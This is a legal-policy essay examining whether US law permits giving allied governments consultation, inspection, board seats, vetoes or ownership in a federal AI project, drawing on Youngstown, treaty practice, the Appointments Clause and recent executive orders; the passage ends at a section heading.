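# US constitutional and statutory limits on sharing control of a federal AI project with foreign governments

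## What would sharing control mean, and which parts of US law does it touch?

Several researchers have proposed that the United States develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a government-directed project and give allied governments a part in running it. Most of the writing on these proposals is about whether sharing control would be wise and whether Washington would ever agree to it. Whether US law allows it depends heavily on what the ally receives. The President can make some commitments alone. Others need an Act of Congress or a treaty, which in US law means an international agreement that the President makes with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Constitution may rule out a few commitments even if Congress and the President both want them.

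### Two published designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, sketches a design more generous to the allies. A new international organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, at lower cost. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models (the most capable of their day) outside the project, and the project would hire one or more private companies to do the work. The author expects the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give people something definite to criticise.

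Votes are allocated by equity. The United States gets 52%, the other founders get 15% (between them, since otherwise the figures would not add up to 100), and countries that agree not to train their own frontier models get 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to later members, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include deploying a model, setting the basic rules for its behaviour, and releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four of the others could block a decision the United States wanted.

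The draft treaty in the note's appendix drops the condition about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. The draft leaves open whether equity without a vote still counts towards the total. If only the founders vote and other equity doesn't count, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, or 78%, and can take even major decisions alone. If other equity does count, the nine founders together hold 67%, just over two thirds, so nearly every ally has a veto, which makes this a very different institution legally.

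Allies would hold physical means of control as well. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also keep one part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require six of the nine parts. The stated purpose is to prevent the United States from seizing the whole project once AGI exists.

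The model for sharing control is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, though for some of them, including budgets and launches, 8.5% was enough after sixty days without agreement. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for the United States accepting that it cannot always act alone in a body it dominates, though Congress had already passed a statute on satellite communications in 1962.

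Allies would get much less control under the "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that governments and companies pool money for computing clusters that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He considers decision by consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank, and thinks they all risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and the other participants would be informed or consulted, with no explicit decision rights. They would still have some influence because they could bargain before joining and could leave.

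Belfield draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' contributions determined how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how early they got the aircraft. The AI clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and the decision-making arrangements would probably raise few legal difficulties. But Belfield also leaves open the possibility of sending trained weights to licensed bodies in each partner country. That technology transfer would be large enough to come under export law.

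### Federal AI programmes in December 2026

No existing federal programme resembles the Forethought design, and only the Genesis Mission has some features of Belfield's. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Under the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the Secretary of Energy builds and operates a computing platform for training scientific models and running AI agents, and the President's science adviser provides general leadership. The order's only provision on work with other countries directs the science adviser to identify opportunities for "international scientific collaboration", where appropriate.

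The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Several agencies have contributed to it (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026), and it had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

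Japan joined the Genesis Mission in June 2026, with a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams from American and Japanese laboratories are to share both countries' supercomputers. The money is "subject to the availability of future appropriations", which are Acts of Congress that permit federal spending for a stated purpose, so the American share was planned but not yet committed. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) adds that the signed statement of intent gives researchers from each country the same permissions as domestic researchers in the other, that officials were still discussing how to share important data, and that the department expected to name more partners during the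 year. The partnership gives Japanese scientists access, but neither account mentions a vote, a board seat or a veto for Japan.

Two other presidential orders from 2026 do not set up a government AI project, though their titles might suggest one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order of 29 September as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns private developers. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, it creates a voluntary framework in which the National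 Security Agency evaluates their new models. On the published terms, then, no foreign government has a decision right in any of these programmes.

### An example project, and five forms of control

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to pin down. Suppose that the US Department of Energy owns an AI project and runs it with private laboratories under contract. Five allied governments contribute money and chips, and they ask for rights in return. Their requests, in rising order of how much the United States gives up, are these:

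- Consultation. The United States tells the allies before it starts a large training run or releases a model, listens to their objections, and then does what it thinks best.
- Inspection. Allied experts may enter the data centres, read records and test results, and question staff, in order to check that the project is keeping its promises. They cannot order anyone to do anything.
- A board seat. Each ally names one voting member of the board that runs the project. An ally with a seat takes part in every decision but can lose the vote.
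- A veto. Some decisions cannot go ahead if an ally refuses. The five want this for releasing weights, for military use of a model, and for changes to the basic rules of its behaviour.
- A share of revenue, or ownership. The allies receive a percentage of what the project earns, or they own part of the thing itself: chips, buildings, weights.

The categories at the top of this list are a little imprecise. A revenue share alone gives an ally money but no say, whereas part ownership of the weights could matter more than any number of votes. The allies also want to use the finished models, which isn't control in the ordinary sense, but an ally that holds a copy of the weights can run the model without anyone's permission. A government might also get a veto outside the voting rules, as with the kill switches and divided weights in the Forethought design. The legal limits probably depend on more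 than the voting rule.

Each request involves a different body of law, and requests later in the list aren't always legally harder to grant. Consultation raises few legal problems unless it involves secrets. Inspection gives the ally no power over the project, yet it falls under some of the most detailed statutes, which cover classified information, technology exports, and nuclear weapons information. The nuclear statutes matter here because the Department of Energy also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A board seat raises questions under the Appointments Clause, the part of Article II of the Constitution that governs who may appoint federal officers and how. A veto raises the question of how far the government may hand federal power to somebody outside it, which lawyers call nondelegation. Money requires an appropriation, and ownership involves Congress's constitutional power over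 federal property.

### Who decides what the law allows

Very little legal writing addresses this exact question. Forethought offers a draft treaty but does not address whether the United States could lawfully carry it out. Belfield cites a 2024 article by J.N. Baker for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, but that article is about using international law to control advanced AI, not what a US President may promise an ally. Belfield's own legal remarks are about companies. They cover the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and the lawsuits that might follow if firms were forced to take part.

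The closest remark on governance is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which deals with a purely American project. It recommends a board of technical experts that can approve or refuse the training of new models, and says that Congress would have to give the board its legal authority. The paper doesn't work out the legal argument for this. Still, if a board of American experts needs an Act of Congress before it can bind the project, a board with five foreign members probably needs at least that. Most answers for the example project therefore have to come from applying general law to a case that no court has considered.

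That general law starts by dividing federal power among three branches. Congress makes the laws and decides what the government may spend money on. The President heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws, and also commands the armed forces, conducts diplomacy and nominates senior officials. The courts decide disputes, and in doing so can refuse to give effect to a law or presidential act that conflicts with the Constitution. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress have passed and the President has signed, or that two thirds of each house have passed over the President's objection.

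An executive order is weaker. It is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, it must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President, and the next President can revoke it. The Genesis order in the Federal Register ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States. If an order with that clause promised Japan a vote, Japan could not enforce the promise in an American court.

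Where the text of the Constitution or a statute is unclear, a Supreme Court ruling settles the matter for everyone. The Court has not ruled on many questions about foreign governments, and the best available authority on those is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that tells the executive branch what the law permits. Agencies treat OLC opinions as binding, but judges may find them persuasive or disregard them, and OLC sometimes withdraws one. OLC advises the President, and it has often read presidential power more broadly than Congress would.

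OLC opinions carry unusual weight here because few of these disputes reach a judge. To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury of their own, and a foreign official's seat on a federal board often causes none. A citizen who simply dislikes the arrangement could not sue, but a laboratory might be able to if it lost its contract because an allied country's board member cast the deciding vote. An agreement could therefore operate for years under an OLC opinion and then fail the first time someone with a concrete injury challenged it.

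When a court does test a President's claim of power to act, it usually begins with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War a strike threatened steel production, and President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a seizure power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Lawyers most often use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories by what Congress had done about them.

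In the first category, Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the act. The President then has all his own power plus everything Congress can delegate, so a challenge is hard to win. In the second, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on doctrine. In the third, the act goes against the will of Congress. The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the act is lawful only if the Constitution gives the President a power that Congress cannot take away. The Supreme Court adopted this scheme in later cases, though it noted in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) that real cases fall along a spectrum rather than neatly into three categories.

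Different parts of a single agreement with the five allies could fall into all three categories. If Congress had passed a law telling the Department of Energy to consult them, consultation would belong in the first. A presidential promise not to release weights without the allies' approval, with no statute on the subject either way, would probably belong in the second. Giving an inspector nuclear weapons information that a statute forbids the department to share would belong in the third. The President's authority to sign such an agreement therefore has to be assessed separately for each right it grants.

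Jackson's scheme compares the President's power with that of Congress, but some limits bind both. An act in the first category, which Congress has authorized, can still be unconstitutional, and Jackson noted that this usually means the federal government as a whole lacks the power. If the Appointments Clause forbids an ally to choose a voting member of the project's board, an Act of Congress approving the seat would not make it lawful.

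## When can the President agree alone, and when is Congress or the Senate needed?

Allies have reason to care whether a promise is made by the President alone or approved by the Senate or by Congress as a whole, because that affects whether it binds the United States and whether an American court would enforce it.

### The four instruments

In diplomacy, a treaty is any binding agreement between states, but in US law the word usually means only those that go through the Senate. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, and the President may ratify it once the Senate consents by a two-thirds vote. Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that senators can attach conditions and that the President cannot ratify without accepting them. The Senate could consent to the example agreement on condition that no ally receives a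 copy of the weights. If the Senate changed the agreement's text, the allies would also have to accept the change.

Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning American courts apply them directly, as they would a federal statute. Others bind the United States internationally but create no rights in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A self-executing provision also prevails over an earlier Act of Congress that conflicts with it, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements That Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996). This could matter if an older secrecy statute blocks allied inspectors.

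A congressional-executive agreement needs only an ordinary Act, which Congress can pass before or after negotiations. In 1792 Congress let the Postmaster General arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices, and in 2018 it authorised agreements with foreign governments on sharing electronic data. In 2020 it approved the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, which the President had already signed. The United States joined the World Bank, where members' votes are weighted, under an Act of 1945. In US law, such an agreement has the same force as a statute.

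Congress can set terms when it authorises an agreement in advance. In trade, it often lists negotiating objectives and offers a fast vote on agreements that meet them, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) notes. A law ordering the President to negotiate would be more legally doubtful, because the executive branch regards such orders as an intrusion on its powers.

A sole executive agreement rests on the President's constitutional authority. The State Department manual lists four sources of that authority: representing the nation abroad, receiving ambassadors and recognising governments, commanding the armed forces, and seeing that the laws are carried out. Under the manual, the agreement must not conflict with valid acts of Congress. A President can also make an executive agreement under a treaty the Senate has already approved, as with detailed arrangements for American bases abroad.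 The five allies may well have defence treaties with the United States, but a promise of mutual defence is a weak basis for a share in an AI project, and senators have complained before about agreements that relied on an overly broad reading of an old treaty.

The last instrument is the non-binding agreement. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, thirty-five countries made commitments on borders, human rights and scientific cooperation that carried political weight but were not legally binding. State Department regulations generally presume that an agreement is binding unless it says otherwise. Presidents claim the power to make non-binding commitments without Congress. The Senate objected in 1969 to presidential promises of military help, but its resolution had no legal effect. A President could therefore sign a non-binding promise to consult the five governments before each large training run,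 and an official who ignored it would not be breaking the law.

### What the courts have let Presidents do alone

The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, yet Mulligan cites estimates that they make up more than 90% of the international agreements the United States enters. Most of the judicial authority for agreements that Presidents make alone comes from a few cases about money claims between countries.

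In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the United States sued a New York banker's estate for money that a Russian company had deposited with him. The Soviet government had nationalised the company in 1918, and when President Roosevelt recognised that government in 1933, it assigned its claims to such deposits to the United States by agreement. Lower courts dismissed the suit because confiscation was against New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agreement needed no Senate vote and overrode New York's policy. The decision strongly supports presidential power, but the agreement was part of recognising a foreign government, a power the Constitution gives to the President alone.

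*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) went further in one respect, since the President had no exclusive power to rely on. To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, objected. The Court found that no statute authorised the President to suspend the claims, but it upheld the suspension because Presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign states and Congress had gone along with the practice.

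In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not, on his own authority, require state courts to obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death. The authorities had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. The International Court ruled that the United States must review his conviction and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling bound the United States internationally but was not law that American courts had to apply, because the treaties behind it were not self-executing. It said that the claims-settlement cases covered only a "narrow set of circumstances" with a "particularly longstanding practice" behind them.

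Presidents have settled claims by executive agreement since 1799, but there seems to be no comparable line of agreements in which a President, acting alone, gave foreign governments a say over a federal technology programme. A sole executive agreement for the example project would therefore have to rest on the President's general powers over diplomacy and the armed forces. Those powers probably support a binding promise to consult, and they may support more where the law leaves a decision to the Department of Energy. If no statute sets when the department should release model weights, the President can tell the Secretary of Energy to wait. It isn't obvious why the President couldn't promise an ally to do so, though no court has ruled on such a promise.

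Harold Koh, and separately Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro, argue that the President can make an agreement without a specific grant of power if existing law lets the government carry it out, it requires no change in the law, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration relied partly on this reasoning for an agreement on counterfeit goods, and later for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith reply that every agreement needs its own authority in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute.

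On the first view, the department's existing discretion might be enough to support a veto over the release of weights, but on the second it would not be. Even on the first view, an ally could not expect an American court to enforce the promise after *Medellín*. That view also does not help with money or secrets, where statutes already restrict what the department may do.

### Does an agreement this large have to be a treaty?

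An agreement this important might instead need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so that approval by both houses of Congress would not be enough. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, made that argument in 1994 about the Uruguay Round, the trade agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). In his view, some international agreements are treaties under the Constitution whatever the President and Congress call them, and the Treaty Clause requires special deliberation for those agreements. Tribe admitted that the Constitution gives little guidance on which agreements count as treaties, and he did not offer a general test.

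Tribe's argument about losing a veto over trade rulings is especially relevant to shared control. Under the old trade rules, the United States could in practice block an adverse ruling by a dispute panel, because members adopted rulings by consensus. Under the new rules, a ruling would stand unless every member agreed to reject it. Tribe thought losing this veto was enough to set the Uruguay Round apart from all earlier trade agreements. The United States could likewise lose a vote on releasing a model under the Forethought design, and by Tribe's reasoning that would be a reason to require a treaty.

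The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* (1994) rejected Tribe's argument that the trade agreements had to be ratified as a treaty. The Constitution's text was unclear and the courts had not settled the question, so in OLC's view two centuries of practice by the President and Congress were a significant guide. The United States had annexed Hawaii in 1898 by a joint resolution of both houses, after the Senate had rejected a treaty of annexation. Congress had approved NAFTA by statute. Senators could have defended their role if they thought Congress was taking it over, but they had not done so for trade agreements. OLC also pointed out that Tribe's own textbook had said in 1988 that agreements with congressional approval could cover everything a treaty could.

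OLC saw nothing of constitutional importance in the loss of the veto, because only the President could cast it on behalf of the United States, and the President had always been free not to use it. The Act carrying out the agreements also provided that a panel's report would not bind an American court in a suit against a state. That second point would help the example project less, because a vote by allies on whether to release a model takes effect when the Department of Energy obeys it, without any need for a court. OLC said that it was defending the use of an Act for trade agreements like these, and that some agreements might have to be treaties.

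The constitutional scholars Bruce Ackerman and David Golove went much further in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995). By Mulligan's summary, they argued that developments around the Second World War changed the accepted understanding of how the Constitution divides power, and that an agreement approved by both houses became a complete alternative to a treaty. Tribe replied that year that practice could not override the text. In 2001, John Yoo argued that Congress could approve agreements on subjects within its own legislative powers, such as foreign commerce, but that alliances and arms control required a treaty. Under Yoo's rule, a contract for chips could go through both houses, while a promise about the military use of a model might need two thirds of the Senate.

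The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had already rejected that last restriction in November 1996, after Congress had considered a bill requiring a treaty for any substantive change to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union. OLC advised that Congress could authorise such changes by an ordinary Act. Congress can alter a treaty's domestic effects by statute, and the other parties can agree to alter its international obligations. If Congress authorises the President to seek that agreement, the President acts with the combined powers of both branches, the strongest position in Justice Jackson's scheme. OLC cited several military agreements that Congress had approved by legislation, including the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles and two agreements on American monitors and peacekeepers in the Sinai. It did not decide how far a President could change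 treaty obligations alone, but said in a footnote that even if a President can end them alone, it would not follow that a President can add to them.

That opinion concerned amending an old treaty rather than creating a new institution with foreign members, but its reasoning does not depend on the older treaty. A court is also unlikely to overturn an agreement that both houses have approved. When opponents argued that NAFTA should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice between a treaty and an Act was a political question that judges should not decide. An Act of Congress is therefore very probably enough for the example project wherever a treaty would be, and it is likely to be easier to get. A treaty needs up to 67 votes in the Senate, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 there to end debate, plus a majority in the House.

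### The State Department's eight factors

The executive branch chooses the form of an international agreement through a procedure known as Circular 175, after a 1955 State Department circular. The procedure lists eight factors for deciding between a treaty and an executive agreement. The assessments in the right-hand column below are inferences about the example project.

| Factor | The example project |
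|---|---|
| Commitments or risks for the nation as a whole | Small for consultation. Very large for a veto over military use or the release of weights, which favours a treaty |
| Intended effect on state laws | Probably little, unless the allies want protection from state AI or tax laws |
| Whether it can take effect without further legislation | Consultation can. Joint funding, ownership and access to some secrets probably cannot, so both houses would have to act anyway |
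| Past US practice | Mixed: executive forms are common for scientific cooperation, and treaties for mutual defence and arms control |
| The preference of Congress | Unknown for AI. The Senate has asked for treaties on significant military limits |
| Desired formality | High, since the allies are paying for chips and will want a binding text |
| Duration, and the need for speed | The project would last for years, which favours a treaty, but waiting for the Senate could be costly |
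| International practice | A body with voting members usually has a binding charter, which could take either form in US law |

The factors do not settle the matter, and they did not settle it for the Uruguay Round, where Tribe himself counted only four of the eight as favouring a treaty. The Office of Legal Counsel treated the factors as policy guidance and said they were not constitutional tests, so a President who chose an executive agreement against most of them would not be breaking the law for that reason.

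Much of the difficulty comes from putting five different rights into one document. The President could instead cover consultation in a non-binding text and ask Congress for an Act covering money, voting and ownership. That would be less impressive than a founding treaty, but the allies could start attending meetings while Congress debated the rest.

### What the President has to tell Congress

Some of these arrangements need no vote in Congress, but the executive branch may still have to disclose them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because of concern that Presidents were using executive agreements to bypass the Senate, and sometimes making them without Congress's knowledge. The Act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding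 agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. It did not then cover non-binding texts, so a President could avoid this requirement by making an arrangement non-binding.

Congress narrowed that gap in 2022, in a change that took effect in September 2023. The Secretary must now also report "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. As Mulligan explains, it also qualifies if it is the subject of a written communication between the Secretary and the chair or senior minority member of either house's foreign affairs committee. A promise to consult five governments about the most powerful models in a federal project would almost certainly meet the first test. The statement of intent that brought Japan into the Genesis Mission may well meet it too.

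A large exception, which does not apply to binding agreements, covers instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The example project belongs to the Department of Energy, so a promise made under that department's ordinary powers would not qualify. If the Defense Department ran the same project, or if the model-testing part rested on the National Security Agency's powers, the executive branch could leave a non-binding promise out of these reports.

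Reporting also gives Congress no vote. Legislators who dislike a consultation agreement would have to pass a law against it or refuse to fund what it promises. For the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Congress passed a law that required the President to submit the agreement, whether or not it was legally binding, and created a fast procedure for disapproving it. Congress could do the same for an AI agreement, but the general Act includes no such procedure.

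### Promises that limit armaments

Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2573(b)), the President cannot oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a further Act of Congress. The law dates from 1961, when armaments were mostly missiles, bombs and ships. No court decision or published Office of Legal Counsel opinion appears to have settled whether it can apply to an AI model.

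A non-binding promise should fall outside the statute because it does not oblige the United States to do anything. A binding promise to delay the public release of a model built for chemistry or weather forecasting should also fall outside it. The allies' request for a veto over military use fits the statute most closely. A model that picks targets, or finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, functions as a weapon or directs one. Requiring another government's consent before the United States could use such a model looks like a limit on armaments, and for the most capable models the limit's military significance would be hard to deny.

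A promise not to train a model above a certain size is harder to classify. It would restrict a general technology with mostly civilian uses, before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. Calling the model an armament would greatly stretch the meaning of the word, and by the same reasoning a deal about supercomputers might need an Act of Congress. But arms control agreements often restrict development and testing as well as finished weapons, and a government might want a limit on training because it feared what the model would do for a rival's army.

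Whether the statute applies probably depends on the details of the promise. A limit on one civilian project that left the Pentagon free to train any model seems to fall outside it. The Forethought design probably falls within it, because its ban on frontier training outside the joint project would keep the American armed forces from building their own models.

If the statute applies, a President who made the promise alone would be in Jackson's weakest category and would have to argue that the power to command the armed forces overrides the statute. An Act of Congress authorizing the promise would remove this problem. The Senate has asked for more than the statute requires. When it consented to several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements imposing militarily significant limits only as treaties. The Office of Legal Counsel treats an Act as sufficient, so the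 declaration is mainly a political obstacle, though a serious one if the votes are close.

### Old statutes after the tariff case

A President who needs authority from Congress may claim that an existing statute already grants it. The Department of Energy operates under many statutes, some of them decades old, and several let it cooperate with others on research. Its lawyers might read general language in one of these as permission for a joint project with foreign members. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) made it riskier to rely on such a reading.

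The case was about tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the President "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, the Constitution gives taxation to Congress, and the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The majority also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow". That weakens the best precedent for a President who has no clear statute and relies instead on what Congress has generally allowed.

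The majority split over the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a broad or ambiguous phrase, to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it to the tariffs. He made no exception for foreign affairs in this case because the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, thought that IEEPA clearly authorised the tariffs and that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the Chief Justice's section on the doctrine is not binding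 precedent because only three justices supported it.

Justice Kavanaugh counted six justices, including himself, who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. Three were the dissenters, and the other three reject the doctrine in all areas. He called its future in foreign affairs an open question and wondered whether the ruling was "a ticket good for one day and one train only". The count offers little reassurance to a President planning a joint AI project, because three of those six justices voted against the tariffs.

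Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion is probably the most useful guide to how the doctrine might treat such a project. He accepted that the doctrine may apply with less force where the President and Congress both have constitutional authority over a subject, as they do over the armed forces. But in his view it applies in full where the President relies entirely on power from Congress, however useful that power might be in diplomacy. He gave the example of a vague law that could be read to let the President borrow and spend as he pleased. He warned that under the dissent's approach, a President could escape the doctrine by using the money to influence other countries.

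On that reasoning, the President could agree to some of the rights in the example project more easily than others. Consultation is close to ordinary diplomacy, and the President's own powers and a general statute on research cooperation should together support it. Joint spending and part ownership are mostly for Congress to decide. Their scale could also trigger the major questions doctrine, since Belfield's clusters might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to a student loan programme worth $430 billion. A veto over military use falls in between, since the President commands the armed forces but Congress raises and regulates them.

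The lack of precedent would also count against the government. Chief Justice Roberts found it telling that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost half a century. Opponents of the project could make a similar argument about a research statute that nobody had ever used to give a foreign government a vote. The three justices who reject the doctrine would still ask what the statute's words meant in context. In a law about sharing experiments and equipment, "cooperate" does not naturally mean letting a partner forbid the United States to use its own model.

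## Can foreign officials sit on the board that runs the project?

Even Congress cannot authorize an ally to appoint a voting member of the project's board if that member would be an "officer of the United States", a phrase the Constitution does not define.

### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates officers and appoints them with the Senate's consent. For "inferior" officers, Congress may pass a law giving the appointment to the President alone, to a court, or to the head of a department. Congress cannot give it to anyone else, including itself or a foreign government.

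Congress tried to give itself a share of the appointment power in the 1970s, when it created the Federal Election Commission and let congressional leaders choose four of the six voting members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. The commissioners could keep collecting information for Congress, but they could not enforce the law until they were appointed as the Constitution requires.

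The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) expanded that phrase into a two-part test in *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007). A position is an office if it carries some of the federal government's sovereign power and is "continuing". Sovereign power mostly means power to bind the government or private people for the public's benefit, for example by carrying out the laws. It also includes representing the United States abroad and commanding military force. A position is continuing if it is permanent, or if it is temporary but more than a personal or passing assignment. The Supreme Court used similar conditions in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), when it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges are officers.

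Whether an officer is inferior depends on supervision. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) concerned civilian judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to a Coast Guard appeals court. The Supreme Court held that they were inferior officers because presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate supervised their work and they could not make a final decision for the United States without permission. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could cancel a patent, with no superior in the executive branch able to reverse them. The Court held that this power was incompatible with their appointment by the Secretary of Commerce. It remedied this by letting the director of the patent office, whom the Senate had confirmed, review their decisions.

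### A board inside the Energy Department

Suppose the example project has a permanent board inside the Department of Energy, with six American members and one from each of the five allies. The board approves training runs, divides the budget and decides when to release a model's weights.

The board seats are clearly continuing positions. It is less obvious that the members would exercise sovereign power, because the board would manage federal property and research and would not regulate anyone. OLC relied on an 1822 opinion of Maine's highest court that an agent who looked after timber on public land was not an officer. His duties resembled those of a contractor hired to build a prison, and he worked under the governor's rules. But OLC also cited Chief Justice Marshall's 1823 decision that an army "agent of fortifications" was an officer, though he mainly handled purchases and payments.

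The project's board looks more like Marshall's agent. It would spend public money and decide for itself which models to release. If it also decided on military uses, it would come close to commanding force, which OLC lists as a sovereign power. Its voting members are therefore very probably officers, although no court seems to have ruled on a research board of this kind. A single ally's member could always be outvoted, but that doesn't make that member less likely to be an officer, because no single commissioner in *Buckley* could act alone either.

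An ally could still recommend someone and let an American official appoint them. If the Secretary of Energy can overrule the board, its members are probably inferior officers whom the Secretary can appoint. Congress has given the Secretary a general power to appoint the department's officers, and in *Edmond* the Court accepted similar wording for the Secretary of Transportation. If the board's decisions are final, *Arthrex* suggests that the President must nominate each member and the Senate must confirm them, so the ally would have to persuade more American officials to accept its candidate.

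A President could make a political promise to accept the allies' candidates, but a law obliging him to accept them would be much riskier, because the ally would make the real choice and the President would only sign the appointment. The Constitution does not require appointed officers to be citizens, but it does require them to take an oath to support it, and the statutory version of the oath includes a promise of "true faith and allegiance". A retired Dutch scientist might be willing to take that oath, but a serving Dutch official would find it harder, especially if the Dutch government expected to tell that official how to vote.

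### A board that only advises

None of this applies if the allies' representatives have no legal power. OLC treats a purely advisory post as outside the Appointments Clause, citing an 1899 House Judiciary Committee report on a commission created to investigate and report. The committee concluded that the commissioners held no office because they could not decide any question or bind the government. The five allies could therefore choose their own members of an advisory board and recall them at any time.

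The Secretary could follow such a board's advice every time without turning its members into officers. Their status would change if a law or binding rule required the Secretary to follow that advice. An advisory board resembles the arrangement Belfield expects, in which the United States listens to its partners but makes the decisions itself.

When an agency sets up a group with outside members to advise it, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a charter, public notice and open meetings, with exceptions for secret matters. Whether a group of foreign officials counts as such a committee or as ordinary diplomacy probably depends on who runs it. If Congress is passing a law for the project anyway, it could settle the question by including a short exemption.

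The allies might prefer non-voting seats on the board itself, so that they can hear the discussion before a decision. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar arrangement in 1993. Congress had kept two of its own officials on the Federal Election Commission as non-voting members after *Buckley*, and the court held that even their presence was unconstitutional. But the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) treats that case as an application of the principle that Congress may not take part in carrying out the laws it has passed. Allied observers would not increase the power of Congress, so the ruling probably does not extend to them.

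### A board that belongs to an international body

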